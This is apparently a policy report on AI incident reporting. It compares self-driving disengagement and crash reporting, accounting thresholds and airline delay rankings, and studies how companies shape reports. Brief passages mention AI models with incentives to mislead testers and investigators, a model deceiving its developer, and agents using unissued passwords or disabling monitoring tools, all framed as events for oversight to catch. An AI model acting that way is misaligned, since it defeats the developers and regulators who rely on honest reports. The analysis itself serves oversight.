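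The protected approach therefore changes who receives the report and what the recipient may do with it. Agencies without regulatory powers tend to earn more trust because they cannot punish anyone, which is why NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the confidential reporting system that pilots use. Regulators may also have a reason to avoid reports if a long list of accidents would make them look ineffective. California partly separates reporting from enforcement. Cal OES, which receives the reports, does not sue for penalties, but the attorney general does and can also handle the reports.

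The deterrence condition gives this argument some support. In its first form, the cost of disclosure equals the cost of exposure, but a confidential report may cost a lab much less. Suppose that the $50 million consists of $20 million in legal costs, $25 million in lost business and $5 million in staff time. A safe harbour that removed the legal costs would reduce the cost of reporting to $30 million. A lab that concealed the incident would still risk the full $50 million and the $1 million fine, so the chance of exposure needed to deter concealment would fall from 98% to about 59% (30/51). If confidentiality also prevented the lost business, the required chance would fall to about 10% (5/51).

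In this example, protection achieves most of what a billion-dollar fine would, but only because the lab is still penalized for concealment. If the law also excused a lab that hid the incident, the lab would have much less reason to report it. Wei and Heim themselves say that penalties for failing to report may be effective in mandatory systems. Protected reporting conflicts mainly with penalties for the incident itself, because an accurate report exposes the lab to them.

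Protection can fail for other reasons. When American railways tried a confidential system modelled on aviation's, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI, where fierce competition discourages companies from sharing technical details. Hiding a lab's identity would also be hard, because there are so few labs that a description of the model or the test might be enough to identify the developer.

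A safe harbour also gives companies a new way to act strategically, since a lab could file a vague report early to secure protection and leave out the awkward details. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, includes a possible remedy for voluntary schemes. Developers would pay a sum in advance and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. The scheme's managers would already hold the money, so they would not have to sue to collect a penalty. But they would still need a way to find out whether a developer had left something out.

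Others oppose giving up any enforcement. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the privacy advocacy group EPIC criticises a proposal by some US senators to limit technology firms' liability and the states' power to act against them. EPIC argues that the spread of AI makes this a bad time for such limits. They would be hardest to defend if they covered harm to people outside the company, who would lose a remedy so that officials could gain information.

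### Federal pressure and GovAI's mixed proposal

The White House has used both approaches, but for different companies. Its task force told AI developers in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan reported. In November it considered how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The task force urged federal agencies to allow 12 months of regulatory flexibility, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes as meant for companies that suffer AI-driven cyberattacks. If so, the proposed safe harbour would mainly protect victims and give little to a lab whose agent caused the damage. It could still make labs more candid if agencies adopt it, because a lab has less to gain from silence when the victim is likely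 to report.

Labs cannot easily predict how much legal liability a report will create. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules, although experts say existing law may not cover rogue agents. Fischer and Presta point out, for example, that the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intentional access to a computer. Given this uncertainty, a cautious lawyer may advise a lab not to report an incident even if the lab would probably win in court.

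GovAI's September 2026 brief combines mandates with protected reporting. It recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on what data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it. To encourage early and candid reports, it proposes pilot safe harbours. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and officials would follow up and see that the rest of the industry learned from those failures.

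Most of these proposals affect some part of the deterrence condition. A wider definition lets fines apply to more events, preserved data and traceable agents make exposure more likely, and a safe harbour reduces the legal risk of disclosure. Independent investigation is the difficult part, because a lab that reports early may give investigators evidence that its opponents later use in court, unless the safe harbour also covers what the investigators find. OpenAI came under investigation after it notified the EU, and another lab might respond to that example by filing a fuller report or by not filing at all.

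### Where the three views disagree

The case for enforcement, the case for protection and the view that labs will manage their reports lead to different predictions on four points. One is bunching, an excess of reports just on the favourable side of a threshold and a shortage just on the other.

| Disputed point | Labs manage their reports | Enforcement works | Protection works |
|---|---|---|---|
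| Do companies exploit loose definitions? | Yes, they choose the reading that excludes most events | Less so once officials check and close the gaps | Less so if reporting a doubtful event is safe |
| Do thresholds distort the numbers? | Yes, reports bunch on the favourable side | Bunching shrinks when officials examine borderline cases | Bunching matters less because near misses arrive voluntarily |
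| Does checking make reports truer? | Companies move the problem to wherever nobody checks | Yes, if checks are likely and penalties large | Only if checks do not make staff more guarded |
| Do penalties suppress reports? | They lead companies to hide incidents more carefully | No, penalties for concealment bring more reports | Yes, especially when they punish the reported incident |

Matias and Zhang argue that the training of some AI models gives those models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. An inspector with full access to a lab's records might therefore still get a false account if part of the evidence comes from the model, a problem that accountants do not face.

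Counting reports cannot settle most of these disputes. If a state raised its fines and reports fell by 30%, supporters of enforcement could argue that companies had become more careful, while supporters of protection could attribute the drop to companies withholding reports. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a measure that the reporting companies do not control, such as the consumer complaints in Kesari's study.

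## Do companies exploit loose definitions? Disengagement and crash reports from self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a test of whether companies exploit loose definitions, because many of the same companies have been covered by two different reporting rules. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report every disengagement, a switch from self-driving mode to a human driver that met the state's definition. Since 2021, the federal government has required reports of crashes. Companies largely decided whether a disengagement counted, whereas a crash usually leaves a damaged vehicle and often a witness.

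### What counted as a disengagement

The old Californian rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered two kinds of event. In the first, self-driving mode switches off because "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected". In the second, "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to switch it off and take "immediate manual control". Each of these phrases left something for the company to decide:

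- **"Failure"**: The rule did not define the word. A dead sensor is clearly a failure, but a company could treat a badly chosen lane as either a failure or an ordinary imperfection.
- **"Is detected"**: A fault that neither the software nor the driver noticed never entered the count.
- **"Requires"**: Whether safety required a takeover depends on what the car would have done without one, which nobody saw. A company could replay the scene in a simulator and conclude that the car would have coped.
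- **"Immediate"**: A driver who saw trouble coming and took over early may not have needed to act immediately.

Companies also had to explain each disengagement in plain language and give the type of road. But they did not break down their total miles by road type, so an outsider could see how many times a car had disengaged on city streets but not how many miles it had driven there.

Google's first report shows how much the definition matters. A news story reposted by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, gives the figures for the period to November 2015. Google's cars drove 424,331 miles and had 341 disengagements. In 272 cases the technology failed, and in the other 69 the driver took over for safety. Only 13 of those 69 takeovers prevented the car from touching another object. The same driving therefore produces three very different results:

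| What counts | Events | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| All reported disengagements | 341 | 1,244 |
| Takeovers for safety | 69 | 6,150 |
| Takeovers that prevented contact | 13 | 32,641 |

The strictest definition makes the cars look 26 times better than the broadest, although nothing about the cars or the roads has changed.

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, read the rule narrowly. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* describes an incident in November 2017 in which a Cruise test car stopped in a San Francisco crosswalk as the light turned red, and the driver took control and drove it through the junction. Cruise said it left this out of its annual report because the system had not failed, there was no immediate safety need, and the driver had only wanted to avoid blocking the crosswalk. The rule can be read that way, though a car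 stopped in a crosswalk is arguably a safety problem for pedestrians who have to walk around it.

Cruise had earlier reported six "qualifying" disengagements in nearly 2,300 miles of San Francisco driving in November 2016, or one every 383 miles. It declined to explain what "qualifying" meant. Someone involved in the tests said that a single car would normally have four or five safety-related disengagements in several dozen miles. If that means about 40 miles, that rate is roughly 40 times the reported one. The source was anonymous and may have remembered the worst days, but bad memory alone would not easily explain a gap that large.

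### Apple's new category

In a 2017 letter, before it had filed any reports, Apple asked California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to change the rules so that the reports would contain less information, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks California DMV to Make Changes to Autonomous Vehicle Testing Policies* (2017). Apple was concerned about the media coverage that inconsistent reporting could produce.

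Apple then changed its method partway through its first reporting period. AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage frequently by design, reveals letter to DMV* reports that Apple's cars drove 24,604 miles in self-driving mode between April 2017 and June 2018. Drivers took over 40,198 times and the software handed back control 36,359 times, for a total of 76,557 disengagements, or one every 0.32 miles. From July 2018, Apple reported only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. Over the next 56,135 miles it reported 28, or one every 2,005 miles.

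Apple's miles per disengagement had risen about 6,200-fold. At the old rate, it would have had about 175,000 disengagements in the second period and reported only one in every 6,200. Even if its software had become ten times better, it would have reported only about one in 620, so nearly all of the change must have come from the definition.

Apple told the DMV about the new method, gave both sets of figures and described its earlier count as "over-inclusive". It had a point, since its drivers were told to take over whenever the car met a situation beyond its proven abilities, such as a construction zone, and the rule did not require companies to report every precautionary takeover. But the new category looks too narrow. The rule covered any detected failure of the technology, dangerous or not, and Apple's software had been returning control to the driver when it met errors. A neutral reader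 of the rule would probably have counted fewer than 76,557 events in the first period and more than 28 in the second.

The change also made later comparisons misleading. Claims Journal reported that Apple drove about 118 miles per disengagement in 2019, up from about one mile a year earlier, but the earlier figure mixes the two counting methods. Apple's 2019 rate was 17 times worse than in the last five months of the previous period, when it counted only important disengagements. If Apple kept that definition in 2019, as it had said it expected to, the second comparison is fairer, though its cars may also have moved to harder roads.

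### Baidu's sudden lead

The Chinese technology company Baidu reported one disengagement every 205 miles in 2018 and one every 18,050 miles in 2019, which put it ahead of Waymo, Google's former self-driving project. TechNode's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy* (2020) reports that Baidu's four cars drove 108,300 miles in 2019 and disengaged six times. At the 2018 rate, they would have disengaged about 528 times.

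Baidu credited a rapid expansion of its testing. Two industry insiders told TechNode that the company mostly drove in very simple traffic in Sunnyvale, a Silicon Valley suburb. Baidu replied that it tested in "diverse conditions", including urban roads. Readers cannot tell from Baidu's report who was right, because the company left out where the tests took place and described disengagements only in broad categories.

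The changes at Apple and Baidu stand out when compared with the records of Waymo and Cruise. *Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California* (Bigelow, 2019) gives the Waymo and Cruise figures, and Quartz's *Want to know how well China's autonomous cars are driving?* gives Baidu's 2018 mileage.

| Company | Period | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
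| Apple | Apr 2017–June 2018 | 24,604 | 76,557 | 0.32 | |
| | July–Nov 2018 | 56,135 | 28 | 2,005 | × 6,200 |
| Baidu | 2018 | about 18,000 | about 88 | 205 | |
| | 2019 | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 | × 88 |
| Cruise | 2017 | 129,764 | 105 | 1,236 | |
| | 2018 | 447,621 | 86 | 5,205 | × 4.2 |
| Waymo | 2017 | 352,544 | 63 | 5,596 | |
| | 2018 | 1,255,997 | 114 | 11,018 | × 2.0 |

Waymo and Cruise had large test programmes, and their figures improved two- to fourfold in a year. A young programme may well improve faster, so Baidu's jump deserves scrutiny but does not prove manipulation.

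### Vague causes

The disengagement reports for 2017 were so unclear that the DMV made eight companies explain them: Waymo, Cruise, Baidu, Delphi, Drive.ai, Nissan, Telenav and Zoox. According to Consumer Watchdog, companies had attributed disengagements to a "perception discrepancy" or an "unwanted maneuver" without defining these terms. Waymo explained that in a perception discrepancy, a component such as a camera or radar fails to detect an object correctly. That definition would cover both failing to see a pedestrian and misreading a plastic bag.

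The DMV's demand produced explanations for one year but no lasting change. In its report for 2019, Baidu still wrote "perception discrepancy", while its rival Pony.ai described a reckless driver who had cut into its car's lane. In a study for the US Department of Transportation, *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) found that companies gave distinct descriptions in only 4% of the 2022 and 2023 reports. The researchers partly blame the DMV, which had not supplied standard categories.

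### Tesla's missing miles

Tesla reported almost no self-driving miles, so it avoided the question of which disengagements to count. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but a human must supervise it constantly. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. California's testing rules apply from Level 3, and Tesla classed the systems in its customers' cars as Level 2 driver assistance.

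Tesla told the state that it had not operated any autonomous vehicles "as defined by California law" in 2018 (The Robot Report, 2019). For 2019, it reported a single 12-mile drive around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements. Meanwhile, it was collecting data from cars all over the world to develop full self-driving.

This resembles classification shifting in company accounts, since the driving continues but is left out of the figures because of how it is labelled. The label is also defensible, because Tesla tells its customers to supervise the car. But the Level 2 boundary depends partly on what the manufacturer says the system is for, so two cars that behave alike on the road can be classified differently.

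### How much was manipulation?

Miles per disengagement could rise because of better software, easier roads, bolder test drivers or a narrower definition of disengagement, and the public data can't show which. The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* acknowledges that companies might have become more or less cautious between 2018 and 2019 and that outsiders had no way of knowing.

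Driving on easier roads can greatly increase a company's miles per disengagement, but only if it leaves the difficult ones almost entirely. Suppose a car disengages every 200 miles on busy streets and every 20,000 miles on quiet roads. If a company that drove only on busy streets moves half its driving to quiet roads, its overall figure rises only to about 396 miles, because the busy streets still cause nearly all the disengagements. To reach Baidu's 18,050 miles through road choice alone, it would have to do about 99.9% of its driving on quiet roads. A combination of easier roads, better software and fewer precautionary takeovers is a more plausible explanation for Baidu's result.

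Chance also matters when the counts are small. Waymo's cars averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019. At that rate, Baidu's cars would have had about eight disengagements on average over 108,300 miles, and six or fewer about 29% of the time. Baidu's first place is therefore weak evidence that its cars were better than Waymo's, although luck cannot explain the fall from an expected 528 disengagements.

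A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt may look worse than one that tells them to wait, because it will report more disengagements even if its car is safer. Google stressed in its first report that it was not trying to minimise disengagements, because it wanted to learn from them. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid, quoted in Chiu's *Did Baidu really do better than Google's Waymo in California's self-driving report?*, called the disengagement metric "essentially worthless", partly because each company sets its own standard for when a driver should disengage.

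The companies made similar complaints. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called the reports "woefully inadequate" for most uses beyond the DMV's own. Waymo wrote in 2020 that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system, though a year earlier Waymo (2019) had published a chart of its falling disengagement rate and announced a 50% reduction. Waymo changed its mind just after Baidu had overtaken it, but its criticism could still be right. Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid but that others seemed "disingenuous", because companies could have explained their disengagements better.

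Chris Urmson, who ran the self-driving company Aurora, said that when people judge a company by its disengagement rate, test drivers may hesitate to switch on self-driving mode in difficult situations. The company's figures would then improve because it tests less where it most needs to. This would be real-activity management, and every number in the report would still be accurate. According to a lawyer's critique for Fenwick (2020), some people in the industry accused competitors of choosing easier miles over time to appear to make progress. Nobody has published the route data that would confirm these accusations.

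Academic researchers have found the reports useful for studying why self-driving systems fail, but poor for ranking companies. *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) described the data as fragmented and identified shortcomings in the regulations. According to Khan and colleagues, Boggs, Arvin and Khattak later studied 159,840 disengagements between 2014 and 2018. About 147,000 came from two companies, and the researchers excluded these because the descriptions of driver takeovers did not vary. Further exclusions left 5,731, less than 4% of the original number. Apple must have been one of the two companies, since all the other companies together reported only about 83,000. Any statewide total for those years therefore mostly reflects how two companies chose to count.

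In the same studies, drivers started 75% of the 5,731 disengagements and an average of 86% of those in the 2022 and 2023 reports. So in most cases, a company employee following company instructions decided whether there would be a disengagement to classify.

On this evidence, Cruise, Apple and Tesla exploited the loose definition, in the sense that each adopted a reading that kept events or miles out of its figures. There is much less evidence that they deceived anyone. Apple announced its change, Tesla stated its legal position every year, and Cruise defended its reading when a journalist asked. The DMV allowed incompatible methods for years and warned the public not to compare companies.

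### What California uses now

On 28 April 2026, California approved new regulations that abolish disengagement reports. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the regulations in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons that do not point to a failure. The industry had collectively opposed an expansion of disengagement reporting, arguing that other measures were more closely related to safety, and the DMV agreed.

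Officials also write there that the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The rule's text was narrower than that, and Cruise had read it even more narrowly. After more than a decade of reports, the regulator and the companies still did not agree on what "disengagement" meant.

Three kinds of event replace disengagements, and companies must report them every month:

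- **System failures**, for cars with a test driver. The company reports each time the driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilisations**, for driverless cars. The company reports where the car stopped, for how long, how it was moved and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.
- **Hard braking**, for both. The company reports any braking in self-driving mode that cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more.

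The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* closes some gaps in the old rules. Companies must report system failures regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened, so they can no longer use a simulator to argue that a takeover was unnecessary. A company with nothing to report must also say so, which California's AI law doesn't require of labs. This makes hiding failures easier to prosecute, because the company would have to make a false statement rather than stay silent.

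The hard-braking rule leaves the least room for interpretation, because instruments in the car measure every quantity it uses. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared for half a second slows by 3 metres per second, about 7 mph, and the company must report it whether or not anyone thinks it was dangerous. A company could still program its cars to brake just below the threshold, which statistical tests for bunching might reveal. However, the 35 mph condition excludes ordinary residential streets, and the DMV dropped a proposal to make companies explain the causes of each event because the industry considered it burdensome.

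Identifying a system failure still takes judgement. If a driver takes over because the car is drifting towards a cyclist, the company must decide whether the system malfunctioned or the driver was just being careful. But the DMV can check that decision by demanding camera footage and up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before the event.

The new rules also make it harder for a manufacturer to rely on its own label for a car. The DMV may use any relevant information to decide whether a car counts as autonomous, including demonstrations, media reports and the findings of other agencies. If a company advertises that a car can drive itself, the DMV could use the advertisement as evidence. The monthly reports became compulsory only 120 days after the regulations took effect, so there can be only a few months of data so far.

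### Federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, began requiring crash reports in June 2021. Its Standing General Order required 108 carmakers, technology firms and ride-hailing companies to report crashes within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

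The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. If the automated system was on, a company must quickly report any crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or any vehicle involved struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving cars, it must also quickly report any crash after which a vehicle needs towing.

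NHTSA anticipated two ways companies might avoid reporting a crash. A company might argue that the system had switched off just before impact, so the order covers any crash in which the system was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds. A company might also claim that it was still investigating, so the order treats it as having notice of a crash as soon as it receives information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. California's AI law gives much less guidance about when a developer has discovered an incident.

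The penalties are also heavier than the $1 million maximum in California's AI law. A company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. A report filed 100 days late could therefore cost up to $2.8 million.

But the Level 2 boundary matters here too. A company need not report a driver-assistance crash that only damages property, even if a vehicle has to be towed away, but it must report many such crashes if the car is self-driving. Tesla's classification therefore reduces the number of crashes it must report, whereas in California it removed the need to report any disengagements.

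### What Cruise left out

The most serious known case of misreporting under the order concerned a crash that Cruise did report. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. That day, they played video of the crash to regulators but did not mention the dragging aloud, and connection problems interrupted some of the showings. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. It reported that another driver caused the collision and that the Cruise car braked, but not that the car had made the woman's injuries worse.

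The omission came to light because several public bodies were looking into the same crash. The DMV said that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency and had then asked Cruise for the footage. Cruise insisted that it had shown the DMV the full video at their first meeting. The DMV did not accept this and suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The financial penalties took much longer:

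| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine |

Accounts of Cruise's motives differ. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find that the evidence established an intent to deceive regulators. Later in 2024, in an agreement to avoid prosecution, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.

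The fines total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. The suspension, which took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads, hurt the company far more. Vogt resigned as chief executive within a month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition. Under the deterrence condition, the fines count as the smallest part of what Cruise lost by concealment.

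Cruise had to report this crash under any reading of the definition because a pedestrian was injured, but it could choose how to write the narrative, the free-text description of what happened. An AI developer in California will have similar discretion when it writes its "short and plain statement" of an incident.

### Late reports and hidden narratives

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with the order after finding many reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla said the delays were due to a data collection problem that it had fixed.

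That explanation may be true, in which case the delay was a failure of detection or processing. But modern Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, and the order defines notice so broadly that unread data on a company server could count. To decide whether Tesla broke the rule, NHTSA would need to know when the information reached the company and who could see it, which it might find in server records. An inquiry into a late AI incident report would need the same kind of records, and a Californian developer may not have kept them.

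Automatic data transmission also affects comparisons between companies. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so it will report more even if its cars are equally safe. NHTSA warns on its crash-data page that readers need to understand the data's limitations to interpret the data accurately.

NHTSA publishes most of each crash report, but lets a company claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. These are the items that would best explain why a crash occurred. In the files published in 2025, Tesla had withheld its narratives as confidential business information, including those for its new robotaxi service in Austin, while Waymo's were generally public. Outsiders could therefore count Tesla's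 crashes without being able to judge who or what had caused them.

A company may have real trade secrets to protect, and NHTSA can reject a claim of confidentiality. But Waymo competes in the same market and has published its narratives, which weakens the argument that crash narratives necessarily reveal anything valuable. California's new rules partly solve the problem for officials by requiring companies to give the DMV the full content of their federal crash reports.

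### The 2025 changes

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one, and no longer have to file a separate report after ten days, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) adds that they no longer have to file a report every month, and that generally only one of the companies involved in a crash has to report it.

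The longer deadline may improve the first report, because staff have more time to examine the video. It would not have helped in the Cruise case, where staff knew the important fact within hours. The end of compulsory monthly reports probably matters more. A month without a filing may now mean that a company had no crashes, or that it missed or failed to report those it had. California chose the opposite policy less than a year later.

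Accepting a single report per crash removes duplicates, but it also removes a possible check, since officials can compare accounts when a carmaker and a software supplier each describe the same crash. Under the current order, the second company must still report if it has materially different information, but it decides for itself whether the difference is material.

The amended order also normally requires a company to report a less serious crash of a self-driving car if it reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. A bumper repair could cost $900 or $1,100, so whether the company must report the crash can depend on its own estimate. NHTSA limits this discretion by requiring reports of some crashes below the threshold, such as those in which the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved.

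### An event in the street and a judgement in the car

Companies had discretion under both regimes, but they used it at different points.

| | Disengagement reports | Crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A failure, or a takeover that safety "requires" | A physical impact with listed consequences |
| Who else may know | Usually nobody outside the company | Victims, police, hospitals, other drivers |
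| Main room for discretion | Whether the event counts | How and when to describe it, and how to class the car |
| What outsiders could check | Very little | That the crash happened, and often how |

A company could change its number of disengagements 6,200-fold by redefining a category, but it cannot do that with crashes that put people in hospital, because other people keep records of them. The crash reports are far from perfect, but Cruise's omission came out within weeks, while the dispute about its "qualifying" disengagements in 2016 was never resolved.

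AI incidents include events like crashes and events like disengagements. The Hugging Face breach resembled a crash because it had an outside victim. A model's deception of its own developer is closer to a disengagement. Staff must judge whether it "materially increased" a catastrophic risk. Like the old test of whether safety "requires" a takeover, that judgment depends on something that did not happen.

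Legislators could instead follow the example of California's hard-braking rule and require a report whenever an agent uses a password it was not given or disables a monitoring tool, even if the developer sees no danger. Officials would receive many trivial reports, and developers would complain about the burden, as carmakers did. But developers would find it harder to avoid reporting events by defining them narrowly, and inspectors could check the count against the system's logs if the law also required developers to keep them.

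## Do reporting thresholds distort the numbers?

A precise rule such as California's hard-braking threshold leaves companies little to argue about, but they also know exactly which number to stay below. If they adjust events or records to stay under it, their reports will bunch just below the threshold, and outsiders can look for this pattern without access to company files.

### A worked case

Suppose companies must report every outage of an essential service, and must also publish an investigation of any outage that lasts an hour or more. A regulator sorts one year's reports by length:

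| Length of outage | Reports | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 minutes | 102 | | |
| 40–49 minutes | 99 | | |
| 50–59 minutes | 150 | 100 | +50 |
| 60–69 minutes | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| 70–79 minutes | 101 | | |
| 80–89 minutes | 98 | | |

The four outer ranges average 100 reports. Nothing about outages should change abruptly at 60 minutes, so the regulator expects about 100 in each of the two ranges beside the line. There are 150 just below the line and 50 just above it, so about 50 outages have moved from the upper range to the lower one. Each move widens the gap between the two ranges by two reports, which is why a gap of 100 means 50 moves. Those 50 outages are only 8% of the reports in the table, but they are half of the outages that would otherwise have lasted 60 to 69 minutes.

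Such a split would almost never happen by chance, but it could have an innocent cause. If many companies use software that restarts a failed service after 55 minutes, the regulator should expect a cluster of outages lasting just under an hour.

The test also can't distinguish an engineer who stopped the clock early from one who worked faster because the hour was near. De la Rosa and Niebuhr (2019), in *Loss aversion and the zero-earnings discontinuity*, cite a study of marathon times in which more runners finished just inside each hour mark than just outside it. The runners had presumably sped up, since they did not control the clock.

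### Too few small losses

Accounting researchers have applied this test to company profits since the 1990s, using zero as the threshold. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found unusually few small losses and small falls in profit, and unusually many small profits and small rises in profit. One explanation they offered is that people who deal with a company judge it by simple rules of thumb, such as whether it made money.

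De la Rosa and Niebuhr measured the gap in 189,598 quarterly results from American public companies between 1985 and 2018. They fitted a smooth curve to the results away from zero and compared it with the results near zero. They found 2,579 fewer small losses (0.1% to 1% of a company's assets) than the curve implied, a shortage of about 28%, and 2,202 more small profits. The researchers suggest the two figures differ because some companies pushed their profits well above zero, while others that could not avoid a loss took a larger one at once and saved the benefit for later.

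Durtschi and Easton (2005) objected in *Earnings Management?* that the way researchers prepare the data can create such a gap. To compare large companies with small ones, researchers often divide profit by market value, but investors value loss-making companies differently from profitable ones. Suppose one company earns $1 million and another loses $1 million. If investors value the first at $100 million and the second at $25 million, the first has a profit of 1% and the second a loss of 4%. A researcher who defines "small" as within 2% of zero will count the profit as small but not the loss. Over thousands of such pairs, a gap appears just below zero even though no company has manipulated its earnings.

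The choice of companies can have a similar effect. Stock exchanges tend to admit profitable companies, so a sample of listed companies may include too few losses. Durtschi and Easton concluded that the shape of the distribution is not by itself evidence of earnings management. They also showed that the gap disappeared when they used profits in plain dollars.

Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the discontinuity at zero disappeared because Durtschi and Easton had sorted every company's profits into ranges $100,000 wide. A company worth $2 billion can shift its profit by far more than that, so the losses that companies of this size remove are spread thinly over many ranges. A company worth $7.5 million can usually shift much less, so most losses in the range just below zero are too big for it to remove. Small companies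 also supply most of the results near zero, which hides what the larger ones do.

Burgstahler and Chuk divided the companies into four groups by size and used ranges of $20,000, $100,000, $500,000 and $2.5 million. The gap reappeared in the three larger groups, with results still measured in plain dollars. The smallest group was inconclusive because its most common result was just above zero anyway.

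Two other patterns are difficult to explain as artefacts. Earnings per share bunch at multiples of ten cents, and especially at one dollar, where investors have no change from loss to profit to react to. Research cited by Burgstahler and Chuk also found that the gap at zero vanished after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, although the ways of scaling and selecting the data had not changed. Degiannakis and colleagues (2023) supported the 1997 interpretation with a newer test, but noted that the choice of range can affect results.

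How managers cross the line is less clear. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, tested whether companies do it by changing their accounting estimates (accrual management). Companies with small profits did have unusually favourable estimates, but so did companies with small losses, which had no obvious reason to inflate a result that was still a loss. The researchers accept that their method may have been too weak to detect the difference. Companies may also have crossed the line through real changes, such as motivating staff with a clear target. The researchers also found that the gap at zero had shrunk over time while the gap at analysts' forecasts had grown, so managers may have changed targets.

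On balance, the gap is real and managers probably cause a good part of it, though selection and scaling can exaggerate it. It does not show that the accounts are false or that investors are fooled. De la Rosa and Niebuhr found that investors gave less weight to results at or just above zero, and that reaching zero brought no obvious gain in share price. Investors therefore also discount small profits that companies earned honestly, as in Fischer and Verrecchia's model.

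### Flights that arrive 14 minutes late

Airlines are a closer parallel to incident reporting, because the government publishes the results and the threshold defines a failure. The US Department of Transportation ranks airlines by the share of their flights that arrive less than 15 minutes late. Cutting a delay from 40 minutes to 20 therefore does nothing for an airline's ranking, but cutting one from 16 minutes to 14 adds an on-time flight.

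Silke Forbes, Mara Lederman and Trevor Tombe studied this programme in 2015 and found that only some airlines shifted arrival times around the threshold. Those airlines had given employees bonuses tied to the airline's place in the government ranking. In an AI lab, a bonus for a year without reportable incidents could have a similar effect, because it would give the people who classify events a personal reason to keep them below the threshold.

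The airline case also shows how a threshold can misdirect effort. If staff attend first to a flight that can still count as on time, passengers on a flight that is already 40 minutes late may wait longer. The published figure improves without any false records, but passengers as a group may be no better off.

### Staying small enough to avoid the duty

Some thresholds determine which companies must report at all. A company near one can avoid reporting by staying small. This takes more than a favourable estimate, but it exempts the company from all later reports.

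Regulators repeatedly postponed some costly requirements of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act for American companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million. A 2009 study by Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman found that these companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and released more bad news than similar companies that had no such reason to stay small. All three actions tend to hold down the value of a company's shares. A 2018 study by Darren Bernard, David Burgstahler and Devrimi Kaya found that private European companies managed their size to stay below the thresholds for additional disclosure.

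These companies gave up something of value to avoid disclosure, which suggests they expected it to be costly. But the studies concern financial information, and many of the companies were small enough for compliance costs themselves to matter. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model is less likely to be deterred by the cost of filling in a form.

### The lines in California's AI law

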